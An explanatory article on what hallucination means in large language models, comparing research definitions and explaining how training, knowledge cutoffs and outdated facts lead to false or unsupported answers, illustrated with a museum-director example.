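# Hallucination in large language models: what it is and why it happens

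## How does a language model answer a factual question?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them questions they once would have looked up in a search engine or an encyclopedia. Some of the answers are false, some are outdated, and some are not supported by the document the user supplied. All of these are commonly called "hallucinations", though researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers.

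### From question to answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Claude, the model of the company Anthropic, one token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets most of the probability and thousands of others share the rest. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

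P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

A setting called temperature controls how the model picks each token. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely token. At a higher temperature, it picks less likely tokens more often, so the same question can get different answers when it is asked again. If the question is about a village that never appeared in the training text, the model still gives every token a probability and picks one.

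The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network acts on the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, when the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but is not much use as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using further examples and feedback in which people rank several answers and training favours the kind they ranked higher. The training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the model's knowledge cutoff, which takes some work to measure.

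A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without a document or search result in front of it ("parameter" is another word for weight). An answer can also come from the context, which is the text the model can read while it answers, such as the question, the conversation so far and any documents. Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the maximum context for the company's flagship models at up to a million tokens, or roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Applications also add their own material to the context before the user's first message, including notes from earlier conversations.

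In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches passages from a website or a company's files and adds them to the model's context before it answers. The aim is a grounded answer, one whose claims the context supports. A claim that the context does not support is ungrounded, even if it is true.

Many recent models also produce thinking, which is intermediate text before the final answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 among the models that improved their reasoning through extra computation at the time of use. The model generates its thinking token by token, as it does the answer. The final answer builds on the thinking, so an error in the thinking can end up in the answer.

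A model can decline to answer, which is called abstention. The grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions without a proper answer, count "I don't know" and "I am not sure" as abstentions, along with replies that point out what is wrong with the question. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates abstention from refusal on safety grounds by requiring the model to label its reply as an answer, a "don't know" or a policy refusal. The model must also give a confidence between 0 and 100. "I don't know" is a string of tokens with a probability, like the names and dates the model could generate instead.

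Confidence figures are useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a 70% probability are correct. One can get the probability from the model's token probabilities or ask the model to state a number, and the two may differ. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a model that gets most questions wrong is still calibrated if it gives those answers low probabilities.

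### What the weights hold

According to the Anthropic tutorial, the facts that models can recite emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text. This parametric knowledge is a tendency in the model's weights to continue certain text in a certain way, rather than a database that lists every fact with its date and source.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how such tendencies form. They had GPT-4 write passages about fictional things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to the training text of partly trained versions of the open model OLMo. After each training step, they measured the log probability that the model gave to the correct endings of 1,800 test sentences. The probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. Some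 passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, and their gains accumulated even though each gain partly faded before the next appearance. The gains were largest for the exact wording of a passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for conclusions that required combining several sentences. Chang and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models do badly on rarely mentioned facts, because the gains are small and forgetting reduces them.

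In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues describe training as a kind of lossy compression. They trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces and employers are common. They then made no progress for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. After the plateau, the models learned to connect particular people with their birthplaces. To check that the models had learned facts and not just memorised wording, the researchers tested each person with sentence patterns that the training text had not used for that person. As soon as the models had learned facts about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data.

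How well a model recalls a fact depends a good deal on the size of the model and on how much text there was about the topic. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and fitted an S-shaped curve relating recall to a combination of those two quantities on a logarithmic scale. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation across 16 models. At the low end of the curve, models fabricate references that follow the usual template. Recall improves steadily in the middle and levels off at the top. Increasing a model's size mostly improves recall of obscure topics, because recall of famous ones is already good.

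A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activations (intermediate numbers) it receives. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers are needed to retrieve a fact. They gave two open models prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", removed layers from the processing of the name, inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still produced "German". For most facts, retrieval required several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts could also be retrieved through at least one alternative set of layers, which was longer and deeper in the network.

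A language model differs most clearly from a database when a fact changes. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then trained them further on text that gave a different answer. When asked an open question, the models now gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether a proposed answer was correct, they answered yes to both the new answer and the old one. The new text had not stated that the old answer was wrong. Real news seldom does either. An article about an appointment names the new person, and older articles naming the previous one remain unchanged.

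### Where a claim came from

A model's tendency to give a particular answer includes no record of its source, so the words of the answer do not show whether it came from the weights or from the context. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the capital of France. A model answers "Paris" if its document states that Paris is the capital, but also if its document is about snow melting on the hills.

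One can ask a model whether its answer came from a document it was given or from its own knowledge. In this simple setting, the four open models tested usually gave the expected reply, naming the document in the first case and their own knowledge in the second. To find out what the reply depends on, Afendulev and colleagues took a model's internal state after it had processed the question and answer in one run, and copied it into another run with the same question and answer but a different document. The reply followed the copied state every time. That state may reflect that the model used the document, or only that a suitable document was available. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities, nor do they establish that such reports are reliable in general.

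A language model can cite a passage for a claim that came from its weights. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested for this by replacing a value in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that repeats the false value has relied on the passages, and one that gives the original value has relied on its weights. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from the weights. The four models with 3 billion weights or more attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of those claims, about as often as they did to claims that came from the passages. The percentages depend on the test, and they rose when the false date was further from the true one.

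Tracing an answer back to the training text is even harder and requires separate tools. *DataDignity* (2026) compares methods that search a collection of documents for the one that best supports a model's response. It had to use 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia-style articles to establish which document was correct in each case.

Some researchers instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes probes trained to detect whether a model took a name from its weights or from the passage it was given. In half of the set-up, the model had to recall the name because it had been deleted from the passage. In the other half, the model had to read the name from the passage because it had failed to recall it in earlier tests. The best probes reached a macro-F1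 of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect; this score balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over both classes. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages reached about 0.66, so the wording carried some information about the source, but far from enough to identify it reliably.

Probes also complicate the claim that weights hold no dates. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six batches of facts, one after another. A probe could then tell the first batch from the last with more than 90% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The probe detects the order of training, not calendar dates. When the researchers trained the model on an early batch again at the end, that batch moved to the "most recent" position, so an old fact that appears late in training could look new by this measure.

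Many studies of hallucination detection report their results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that has the property in question than to a randomly chosen case that lacks it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the citation experiments, software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the weights. Abbas and colleagues achieved an average of 0.79 by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the disputed token with and without the passages. They still judged the method too inaccurate to act on, given how few of the claims came from the weights.

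### Five answers about a museum

Suppose a museum was founded in 1911. Adams was its director until March 2026, and Brandt is the director now. A model with a 2025 training cutoff might give any of the five answers below. Each would be a fluent sentence containing a name or a year, and which ones count as hallucinations depends on the definition.

- (a) The user asks who the director is and supplies no document. The model answers "Adams".
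- (b) The user asks the same question, again without a document. The model answers with an invented name, which belongs to nobody connected with the museum.
- (c) The user supplies a page that names Brandt as the director and asks who the director is. The model answers "Adams".
- (d) The user supplies a page about the museum that is silent on the founding year, and asks for the year. The model answers "1911", which is true.
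- (e) The user asks for the founding year and supplies no document. The model answers with a false year, the one that most of the training text gave.

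## What counts as a hallucination?

Careful researchers would disagree about which of the museum answers are hallucinations. By one definition, the outdated name in (a) is a hallucination and the true year in (d) is not. By another, (d) is a hallucination because the page did not support it, and (a) is not, because it matches what the model learned in training. The researchers would agree on the facts but disagree about what to check an answer against, and that standard has changed several times since researchers began to use the word.

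### From stray translations to false facts

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to research on images, where it described the useful practice of filling in detail missing from a blurred or damaged picture. It later came to mean an error, such as a caption that mentions an object not in the photograph. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material", but not for those that were merely clumsy.

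Research on summarization made the definition much broader. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any words in a summary that the source document doesn't support as a hallucination, even if they are true. One of its examples is a summary of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, but "2016" still counted as a hallucination because the article didn't mention the year.

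To find out how common hallucination was, Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from computer systems and one from the journalist. Three annotators marked every summary. In 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries, all three agreed that at least one word was hallucinated. The figure for the journalists was 76.9%. Journalists add things they know, and the BBC sentences were written as introductions to the articles, so nobody would call most of these additions mistakes. But when annotators checked the systems' summaries against Wikipedia and Google, only 7.8% of the best system's summaries contained hallucinations but were still true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that true additions are acceptable in a summary, although their definition counts them as hallucinations.

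They also divided hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, a distinction that later authors changed, sometimes without noticing. The 2020 version sorts hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses something in the document, as when one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", combining a man and an office that the article mentioned. An extrinsic hallucination brings in something from outside, such as the invented name "Nigel Goldsmith". Ji and colleagues instead sort hallucinations by their relation to the source. Their intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the first approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. Their extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two versions usually agree, but they classify museum answer (c) differently if the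 page never mentions Adams. The name contradicts the page, so it is intrinsic for Ji and colleagues, but it came from outside the page, so it is extrinsic in the 2020 sense. Ji and colleagues' version is now the usual one.

"Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation" defines hallucination generally as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Faithfulness here means agreement with the source, while factuality means agreement with the world. The survey counts even a person's real email address or phone number as a hallucination when a model reproduces it from its training text, because the input did not contain it.

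This standard is hard to apply to a chatbot, since most questions come without a document. Ji and colleagues had noticed that research on question answering tended to treat world knowledge as the source. The following year, *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reported that recent work on large language models used "hallucination" only for statements that were false or that nobody could verify. The term no longer covered true additions, which the paper describes as helpful.

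Many surveys now keep both meanings. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", and adopt an earlier survey's division into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination either contradicts a known fact (the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah) or invents something (Sarah Collins travelled to Mars in 2022). A faithfulness hallucination departs from the instructions, the supplied text or the model's own logic. This last kind includes answering 50 to 5 + 5 × 5, an ordinary arithmetic mistake that involves no source text. The older terms are also used less precisely now. Alansari and Luqman define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source document, but their example is a model naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride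 and Prejudice* when no document was supplied.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further by including temporal disorientation and ethical violations. It redefines extrinsic hallucinations as those "inconsistent with training data or reality". An outdated answer like (a) is consistent with the training data but not with reality, so whether it counts as an extrinsic hallucination depends on how one reads the "or".

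### The training data as the standard

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose separating those two standards in *HalluLens*, a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and factuality as whether the output agrees with the world. They argue that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to establish and is sometimes controversial, whereas one can judge hallucination by checking a model's output against its training data and input.

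In their first example, someone asks a model with a September 2023 cutoff when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers 2021, in Tokyo. After the 2024 Paris Games that answer is false, but it matches the training data, so it is a factual error, not a hallucination. In their second example, a user supplies a document in which the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but still a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

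Bang and colleagues keep the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but redefine the second. An intrinsic hallucination is still inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic one is now inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the input. For example, a model hallucinates extrinsically if a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and the model praises its collection of novels. Ziwei Ji and Yejin Bang worked on both this paper and the 2022 survey, but the new definition changes how one of the survey's examples is classified. A real phone number recalled from the training text was a hallucination under the survey's definition, but it no longer is, because it agrees with the training data.

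Under this definition, a claim is not a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if other parts contradict it. A model that repeats a myth is therefore not hallucinating if a web page in its training data states the myth. But a claim that blends several sources is a hallucination if none of them supports it. If half the training text about a museum dates it to 1911 and the other half to 1921, neither year would be a hallucination, but 1916 would.

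When a model's training data doesn't cover recent events, a question about them can lead to either an outdated answer or a hallucination. For example, a model asked who holds an office might name last year's office-holder, which is outdated, or make up a successor, which is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues list missing up-to-date knowledge among the causes of extrinsic hallucination, since a model may invent something to fill the gap.

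This definition is hard to apply because companies rarely publish their training data. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. One task consists of 5,000 short questions, which a language model writes anew from Wikipedia pages for each test so that nobody can train on them. In another, the model being tested writes at least a paragraph, and software splits the text into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues left out web search at this step because it would test the claims against the current state of the world rather than the training data. In the third task, the model is asked about things that do not exist, such as an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and must admit that it does not know about them.

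The stand-in works well for the nonexistent animal, which should be absent from any training data, but less well for the short questions. A model that picked up a wrong date from some other website is marked as hallucinating, though by the definition it did not hallucinate. Sorting such cases properly requires searching the training text itself, as the benchmark HALoGEN does when it classifies a model's errors.

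### A reference world, a view and a policy

For Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, all the earlier definitions have the same structure and differ in what fills it. Anyone who reports a hallucination has assumed three things, usually without stating them:

- The reference world, W, is whatever settles the truth for the task at hand. It could be a news article, a database, the current state of a web page or a position in a game of chess. Formally, W consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs) and rules about which combinations are allowed.
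- The view, V, is the part of W that the model can see for a given input, which may be all of it, a few retrieved passages or nothing.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when two of them disagree. For example, a retrieved document may override the model's memory.

Given an input x, one splits the model's output y into a set of separate claims, C(y). A truth function T then marks each claim as true, false or unknown under W and P. The output hallucinates if and only if

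T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

An output counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false claim. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels that explore alienation and surrealism. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize. The answer is a hallucination even though the model had no document to consult, because V was empty but W still contained the list of winners. The definition also covers programs that act. If an agent's output states that it will click the "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", the output falsely implies that the page has a "Submit" button.

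Liu and colleagues open with an example that shows why researchers need to state their assumptions. A model reads the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would probably call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but one who works on general questions would not, because it is true. In the new notation, the first researcher takes the passage as W and lets it override everything else, while the second takes the real world as W. Once both have stated their choice, the only question left is which W suits the user.

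The framework works well for contradictions like this one, but less well for claims whose status is unknown. Another of the paper's examples concerns Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film. According to a retrieved page, Freedonia has no real capital, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. The first claim is false. The second is unknown because nothing in W confirms or contradicts it, so the output counts as a hallucination only because of the capital. If the model had given only the population, which it also made up, the output would not have counted as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues accept this, and want evaluators to mark such claims as unknown or ambiguous without automatically treating them as hallucinations. In HalluLens, an unverifiable answer to one of the short Wikipedia questions does count as a hallucination.

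The framework also misses claims that are true but unsupported, such as the correct year for the London election in the earlier summary. The year is unknown if W is the article and true if W is the real world, so it isn't a hallucination under either choice. Maynez and colleagues did count it as one, and the framework is supposed to include their definition. Treating the article as complete, so that whatever it leaves out is false, would make the year a hallucination again, and the paper's own example of a summary does describe its source as "complete and authoritative". But that would label a correct date "false" only because the article didn't mention it.

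The paper is also inconsistent about whether errors that come from incentives count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues write that their definition targets only errors in the model's internal picture of the world, and excludes cases in which training has taught a model to sound certain when it is not. But their formal definition has no such exception, because it depends only on the claims in the output. Elsewhere they allow that a model could have an excellent internal picture "and still hallucinate by making overconfident statements". The formal definition is easier to use, since an evaluator can read the output but usually cannot tell why the model produced it.

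Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete W to consult for general questions. They recommend a fixed, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The date matters for answers that were once true. "Adams" is correct if judged by a snapshot from the time of training, but a hallucination if judged by today's facts.

### Only confident errors

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. Unlike the definitions so far, this one depends on how sure the model sounds. A wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1921" would count as an expression of uncertainty instead, because the reader can tell that it needs checking. They examined 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and found that 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error.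 They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

Kim and colleagues classify hallucinations by asking the question again with different wording, instructions and temperatures, but without adding hints. If the model gets it right at least once, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The term comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. If the model is confidently wrong every time, they call the error a "confabulation". About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels. More rewordings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on the true share.

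The labels depend heavily on whether the prompt invites the model to express uncertainty. Kim and colleagues tested two small open models on trivia and other factual questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to reply "I don't know", the figures became 4% and 32%. Part of this change comes from the labelling rule. If a model never gets a question right and expresses uncertainty under even one version of the prompt, the question counts as uncertainty. A user who asked the original question may still have received a confident falsehood, which the definition was meant to identify.

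Kim and colleagues name missing current information, the result of a knowledge cutoff, as one cause of confabulation. On their account, outdated answers are therefore hallucinations, which directly contradicts Bang and colleagues.

### The museum answers classified

The table applies five of the definitions to the museum answers. In the column for Liu and colleagues, W is today's facts, and a supplied page overrides the model's memory. The last column assumes that the model sounds certain regardless of the question's wording.

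| Answer | Maynez and colleagues | Alansari and Luqman | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Outdated name, no document | No source to check | Yes | No, matches the training data | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Invented name, no document | No source to check | Yes | Yes, extrinsic | Yes | Yes |
| (c) Outdated name, page names Brandt | Yes | Yes | Yes, intrinsic | Yes | Yes |
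| (d) True year, page silent | Yes | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, if the answer should come from the page | No | No |
| (e) False year common in training text, no document | No source to check | Yes | No, matches the training data | Yes | Yes |

Only (c) is a hallucination in every column. Alansari and Luqman's definition covers all five answers because it includes both false and unsupported claims. The entry for Bang and colleagues under (d) requires some interpretation. They describe intrinsic hallucinations as content that contradicts the input "or is not supported by" it, which fits a year that the page never mentions. But if the user attached the page as background and wanted the year from any source, the model seems to have done nothing wrong.

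The column for Liu and colleagues depends on the choice of W. If W is the training text, (a) is no longer a hallucination, and whether (e) is one depends on P, because the training text contains both years. The false year counts as true if P follows the majority and as false if P trusts the museum's own website.

### Should it be called hallucination at all?

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. Ji and colleagues defend using the term for generated text by arguing that a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, and that hallucinated text likewise reads as though it were based on something real. Critics reply that a language model perceives nothing. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) warns that the word misleads people who take it literally, since it suggests a disordered mind when the model is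 only generating text from learned patterns.

The most popular replacement is "confabulation", the medical term for false memories that patients report without meaning to deceive anyone. *Confabulation* (2024) argues that the word does not imply that models have senses, is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and does not suggest malice. The paper concedes that the word is still a psychiatric analogy and still treats the model as a person. Researchers have also begun to use it in incompatible ways. Some use it for a mismatch between what a model outputs and what its internal activations indicate is true, which suggests that the model has the information. Kim and colleagues use it for an error where no rewording brings out the right answer, probably because the information is missing or inaccessible. They also cite a survey in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication",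 a word that advocates of "confabulation" wanted to avoid because it sounds deliberate.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object to the metaphor of hallucination and also argue that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) agrees, because the same process generates true and false sentences.

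"Bullshit" has some force as a description of the whole activity, but it cannot replace "hallucination" as a name for errors. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the paper, quotes Frankfurt's statement that bullshit "need not be false". All five museum answers would therefore be bullshit, including the correct one, and so would "Paris" as the capital of France. Frankfurt's bullshitter also tries to deceive people about what he is up to, and it is not obvious that a program does this. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshitter and claim only that the models are clearly at least one of them.

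Researchers who keep the word "hallucination" mostly do so for practical reasons. Liu and colleagues think it is too entrenched to ban. Kim and colleagues keep it as the general term because "confabulation", in its clinical sense, fits only some of the errors. Keeping it seems right. The critics have a good case against the metaphor, but changing the word would not settle whether an outdated name or a true but unsupported claim counts as one of these errors.

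### What hangs on the choice

The remedy for an error depends on its kind. Bang and colleagues point out that a model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when it is uncertain, but this teaches it no new facts. Supplying documents can improve factuality, and an outdated director's name needs this remedy. The model may not decline to answer in that case, because all the training text about the museum listed Adams as its director, so the model has no reason to be uncertain.

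Whether a method appears to work also depends on how hallucination is defined. Kim and colleagues tested seven methods that detect hallucinations from a model's uncertainty. When the model was told to give only an answer, the methods gave their highest average score, 0.61 out of 1, to questions on which the model had expressed doubt. The averages were 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. If a benchmark counts expressed doubt as hallucination, such a method can do well by flagging answers in which the model already says it is unsure. Among the errors that the methods flagged, attempts at correction fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations.

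The definition of hallucination affects which theoretical results apply. A well-known theorem about why models guess concerns plausible falsehoods, so it doesn't apply to true claims unsupported by a document. The same model can also have quite different hallucination rates depending on whether researchers count unsupported true claims, outdated answers or both.

The right standard for a user depends on the task. Someone who asks a chatbot when a museum opened wants the correct year and may not care where it came from. A doctor reading a machine-written summary of a patient's record needs every statement to come from the record. If the summary mentions a penicillin allergy that is not in the record, that is a serious fault even if the patient has the allergy, because the doctor cannot confirm it from the record.

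## Why do models give answers that used to be true?

A model may name Adams as the museum's director in late 2026 for either of two reasons. An older model, with training data that ends in 2025, has no information about Brandt's appointment and could give the right name only by luck. A newer model, with data that runs to the summer of 2026, has been trained on a few months of articles about Brandt but years of articles about Adams, and may still answer "Adams". Only new information can help the older model, but the newer one already has Brandt's name in its weights and might give it in response to a better question.

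The two errors look the same, and the usual tests don't separate them. Question sets such as TimeQA and FreshQA are used to mark an answer as right or wrong for a given date. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* that such a score doesn't show whether the newer fact was missing from the model's weights or the model was just less likely to produce it than the older one.

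### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a cutoff date, which is the date of the newest training text, but the rest of the text may be much older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the "effective cutoff", the date of the version of a source that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the model's perplexity on each version, which is high when the model predicts a text poorly. The month with the lowest average perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

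For three models trained on the Pile, an open text collection, this method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. For a RedPajama model, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, it gave mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia texts in that training data were older versions. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for large models. A Common Crawl release from 2023 contains many old page versions, going back as far as 2016. Software meant to remove duplicates missed many copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers.

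In one case, removing duplicates made a model's knowledge older. The Pile deliberately repeats its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of the Pythia model trained without these repeats had an earlier effective cutoff, because old copies from the web made up more of its training data on Wikipedia's topics.

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers may have cleaned their data better since. But the finding helps explain why a model with a stated cutoff of June 2026 might not answer "Brandt". Its training data might contain one recent copy of the museum's page and a dozen older copies that name Adams.

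*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) measured models' cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the score of a particular tennis match. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which a model's average score changed abruptly. xAI's Grok-4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell, close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4's average dropped twice, from 1.25 on events before February 2023 to 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 on later ones. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 matches only the second drop. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a single drop in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff.

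Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have gone through separate training stages, for example a main stage with data up to early 2023 and a lighter update later. But at least twelve of the models, from nine companies, had their first drop in February 2023. So many training schedules seem unlikely to coincide, so the drop may partly reflect the choice of questions or a change in the web text that all the companies use. The prompt also included an instruction to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in its three periods, so some of its low scores may come from caution rather than missing knowledge.

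Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before the measured drop, and Grok-4's answer was about a year too early. Models also differ in how they handle questions about events after their last drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of them, gpt-oss-120b 32%, and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. Many of these questions contain a late date or describe an unfamiliar event, which gives a model some reason to decline. A question like "Who is the director of the museum?" contains neither, and the model can answer it with a name from its training data.

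### Facts that changed after the cutoff

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of such changes in models' activations. They define a fact φ as an entity and a relation, such as Pennsylvania and its head of government. For 1,342 facts, they took the full list of office-holders or owners, with dates, from the public database Wikidata. Let τ be the cutoff of a model θ, t_now the date of the Wikidata copy (April 2026), and a*(φ, t) the recorded answer at time t. The fact has drifted for that model if and only if

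a*(φ, τ) ≠ a*(φ, t_now).

Whether a fact has drifted for a model depends only on dates, so a fact can drift even for a model that never learned the earlier answer. The same fact can have drifted for one model but not for another with a later cutoff.

The researchers asked six open models 3,511 questions, each about a particular year. The models had 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. The researchers analysed five categories of answer, shown here with examples from Llama-2.

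| Category | Has the fact drifted? | The model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Right for the year in question | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Coach of PSG, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
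| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | A name that matches no recorded holder | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

"Adams" from a model with a 2025 cutoff would be obsolete-current, because the answer was still correct when training ended. Stale recall is a stranger error, because the answer was already outdated by then. Tuchel had left PSG before Llama-2's cutoff, so the model missed a change that its training data could have covered, in addition to later changes that it couldn't have. On drifted facts, all six models gave more names that matched no office-holder in Wikidata than outdated names of both kinds combined (864 versus 355 for Llama-2). Some of the 864 may be real office-holders whom Wikidata omits or spells differently.

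For each model, Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe to predict drift from the model's activations at the start of its answer. They used four-fifths of the facts for training and the rest for testing. The AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98, but the probe could do well just by detecting the year, because questions about later years more often concerned drifted facts. When they used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.93.

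On the same questions, methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. They included token probabilities, a check of whether repeated answers agree in meaning, and probes trained to detect errors or uncertainty. Elbadry and colleagues don't present this as a ranking, since only the drift probe had learned from examples labelled as drifted or not. But the result means that a confident answer may well be outdated. A model can name the same former coach every time, and a method that looks for disagreement between answers will then find none.

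The drift probe also detected something other than doubt. When the researchers removed the activation directions that best predicted correctness and uncertainty, then retrained the probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

Another probe separated stale recall, one kind of outdated answer, from fabricated answers (confabulation) with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99. It wasn't tested on obsolete-current answers, the most ordinary kind of outdated answer and the kind in the museum example. The lowest AUROC, for Qwen-2.5, is very uncertain because that model gave only 18 stale-recall answers in the whole dataset.

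### How can a model signal a change it never saw?

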